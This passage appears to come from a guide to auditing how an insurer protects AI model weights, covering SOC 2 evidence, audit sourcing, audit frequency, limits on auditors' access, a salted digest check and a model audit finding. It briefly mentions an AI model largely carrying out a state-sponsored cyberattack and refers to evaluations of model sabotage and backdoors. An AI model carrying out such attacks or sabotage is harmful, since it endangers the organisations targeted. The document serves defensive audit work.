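An overall favourable opinion can still come with exceptions. Suppose the accountant checked 25 departures and found that two people had kept their access too long. By the same method as for clean samples, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. The insurer should ask whether either person could read the weights.

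SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer has to operate. If the developer's controls depend on the insurer cancelling its former employees' credentials, and the insurer fails to do so, a clean report offers no protection.

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at frontier developers covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. A certificate designed for AI security could help. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry scheme with outside audits and a public register of certified developers, though they think its standards might be weaker to encourage companies to join.

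A Type 2 report that names the weight storage, covers most of the year and explains its exceptions is reasonable evidence about access controls. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much weaker evidence on that point. If the developer won't say whether its report covers the weights, the auditor should tell the board that this part of the audit has no adequate evidence.

### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced audits

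Companies can employ their own auditors, combine them with outside specialists (co-sourcing) or pay a firm to do nearly all the work. Gomez and colleagues compare the options for frontier developers, but the trade-offs are similar at the insurer:

| Arrangement | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the systems, can follow up over years and keep sensitive data inside the company | Outsiders may doubt their independence, and few people know both auditing and machine learning |
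| Co-sourced | The company gets specialist skills and can limit what outsiders see | Someone has to coordinate the work and settle who owns each finding |
| Outsourced | A firm can start quickly with established methods and experience of other companies | Sensitive information leaves the company, and the firm may also want to sell it consulting or software |

A company can change who does its internal audit as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

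Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an in-house head of internal audit who can call on outside specialists. This suits the insurer too, particularly since one of its two suitable auditors advised on the registry's design. The insurer could hire a specialist for ten of the 40 days, mainly for the access exports and the staged theft, and let her work with dummy files.

### How often to audit and what to automate

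Updating the audit plan is much cheaper than doing more audits, so a company can do it more often. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and suggests updating the plan as often as monthly where conditions change quickly. As an example of rapid change, Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the model did most of the work.

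Annual audits are the usual choice for high-risk areas. They are predictable and leave staff time for other work, but frontier developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits shorten that interval but require many more interviews and document requests. They make most sense for a limited period after a serious incident, to check that the repairs last. A rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance, suits a sudden problem that the audit plan does not cover.

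In continuous auditing, software tests controls automatically all year. It can find a problem within hours, but someone has to build and maintain it, and it works only for questions with a clear answer:

| Software can check whether | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| Each file matches the signed manifest | The explanation for a mismatch is believable |
| Former staff still have working accounts | Current staff still need their access |
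| Each copy has an approval | The approver understood the request |
| Read logging is on | The logs would reveal a realistic theft |

An annual audit, a quarterly review of the plan and automated versions of the checks in the left column would probably be enough for the insurer.

An auditing program that reads the weights to hash them would become the nineteenth identity with access. The insurer can reduce the added risk by running the program in an isolated environment that can send out only digests. IT should be responsible for any check it depends on every day, because otherwise the auditors would be operating a control they later have to assess. The auditors can test IT's check by planting a harmless mismatch and seeing whether anyone responds.

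Generative AI can help with some of the paperwork. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes prompts that the IIA published in August for planning, testing and reporting. But an auditor shouldn't paste the insurer's access list into an outside chatbot, because a thief could use the list to choose a target.

### Limiting the auditor's own access

Auditors can leak weights like anyone else, and a criminal may find their laptops easier to attack than the serving machines. Their notes are also sensitive, because by the end of the inventory and access tests, the insurer's auditor has recorded where all 17 copies are and which accounts can reach them.

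Gomez and colleagues propose tiered access. General auditors would read policies and personnel records on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists would examine sensitive material in a clean room. This is an isolated environment, often a virtual desktop, that has no outside network connection and blocks copying, external drives and screenshots. The company would log everything the specialists do. For material as sensitive as an encryption key, specialists may have to come to a secure room in person.

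Time and rate limits reduce the risk further. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited and rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. The insurer's auditor should likewise have credentials that expire.

An auditor of weight protection needs logs and system settings but seldom needs a copy of the weights. Permission exports, restore tests and staged thefts with dummy files all work without one. However, a company can use security as an excuse to keep auditors away from its problems. Gomez and colleagues warn that withholding technical information severely weakens a system-level audit, though they put weights in the same category as logs and system settings.

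Even a digest check can be done under observation. An engineer could read the expected digest from the manifest without hashing anything, so the auditor chooses a random number and asks for

SHA-256(random number followed by the file)

Someone independent of the engineer runs the same calculation on a trusted copy. If the results match, the engineer's machine had access to the right file. The auditor still has to watch the command run on the serving machine, because the engineer could otherwise run it on a good copy stored elsewhere.

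Some work does require the weights, such as scanning them for a backdoor or repeating a compression. The auditor can do this work in the clean room and take out only the result.

Written answers from the company being audited can give useful but limited assurance. The IIA regards evidence as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source. METR, for example, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

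On balance, an organization can reasonably stop auditors from taking weights away, but not from exporting permissions or reading original logs. The security team shouldn't have the final say on these restrictions. If management and the auditor can't agree on one, the IIA requires the head of internal audit to take the disagreement to the board.

### A complete finding

The insurer's access discrepancy could appear in the audit report like this:

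| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Only the 12 identities named in the access policy may read the weights. |
| Condition | On 14 October 2026, 18 identities could read them. The policy did not name the notebook server, the AI coding agent, two IT administrators, the supplier's support account or the backup software. |
| Cause | The insurer compiled the policy from staff requests. Nobody has the job of comparing it with actual permissions, and accounts used by programs and suppliers have no owner. |
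| Consequence | Someone could copy the weights through an account that nobody approved. The six identities add roughly $45,000 a year to expected loss. The auditor found no misuse, but the insurer did not log reads before May. |
| Rating | Medium |
| Action | Remove five identities' access. Add the backup software to the policy and give its account an owner. Compare the policy with actual permissions every month. |
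| Owner | Head of IT operations |
| Date | Access and policy corrected by 30 October 2026, and first monthly comparison by 30 November 2026 |
| Retest | In March 2027, export the permissions again and try the five identities' old routes with a dummy model. Before one monthly comparison, add an unapproved test account and see whether IT finds it. |

The cause deserves the most care. If the auditors blamed a forgetful engineer, management would remove the five identities' access, and new identities with access would probably accumulate by the following autumn. The monthly comparison addresses why nobody noticed.

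The rating is medium because the expected loss is modest and there is no sign of misuse. It should rise to high if tests show that the model can reproduce customers' medical details. The head of IT operations might argue for a low rating, or insist that the two administrators need their access. The IIA does not require auditors to change a result without a valid reason, and the report can set out both positions.

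The missing checkpoint needs a separate finding because the insurer can't establish whether anyone copied it before an engineer deleted it. The IIA has auditors decide whether being unable to obtain relevant evidence is itself a finding. Gomez and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company deleted log data on schedule before investigators could use it. They rate it medium and recommend keeping records of suspicious activity longer.

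The full report names accounts that someone could attack, so only the people who have to fix them need it. The audit committee can work from the numbers, the consequence and the deadline.

The auditor needs to retest access in March before closing the finding, even if IT has emailed to say that the work is finished. If nothing else has changed, the auditor should find 13 identities with access, all named in the policy. The old routes should fail, and IT should have caught the test account. If IT missed it, the finding stays open even though the five identities have lost their access, because the next unapproved account could go unnoticed too.
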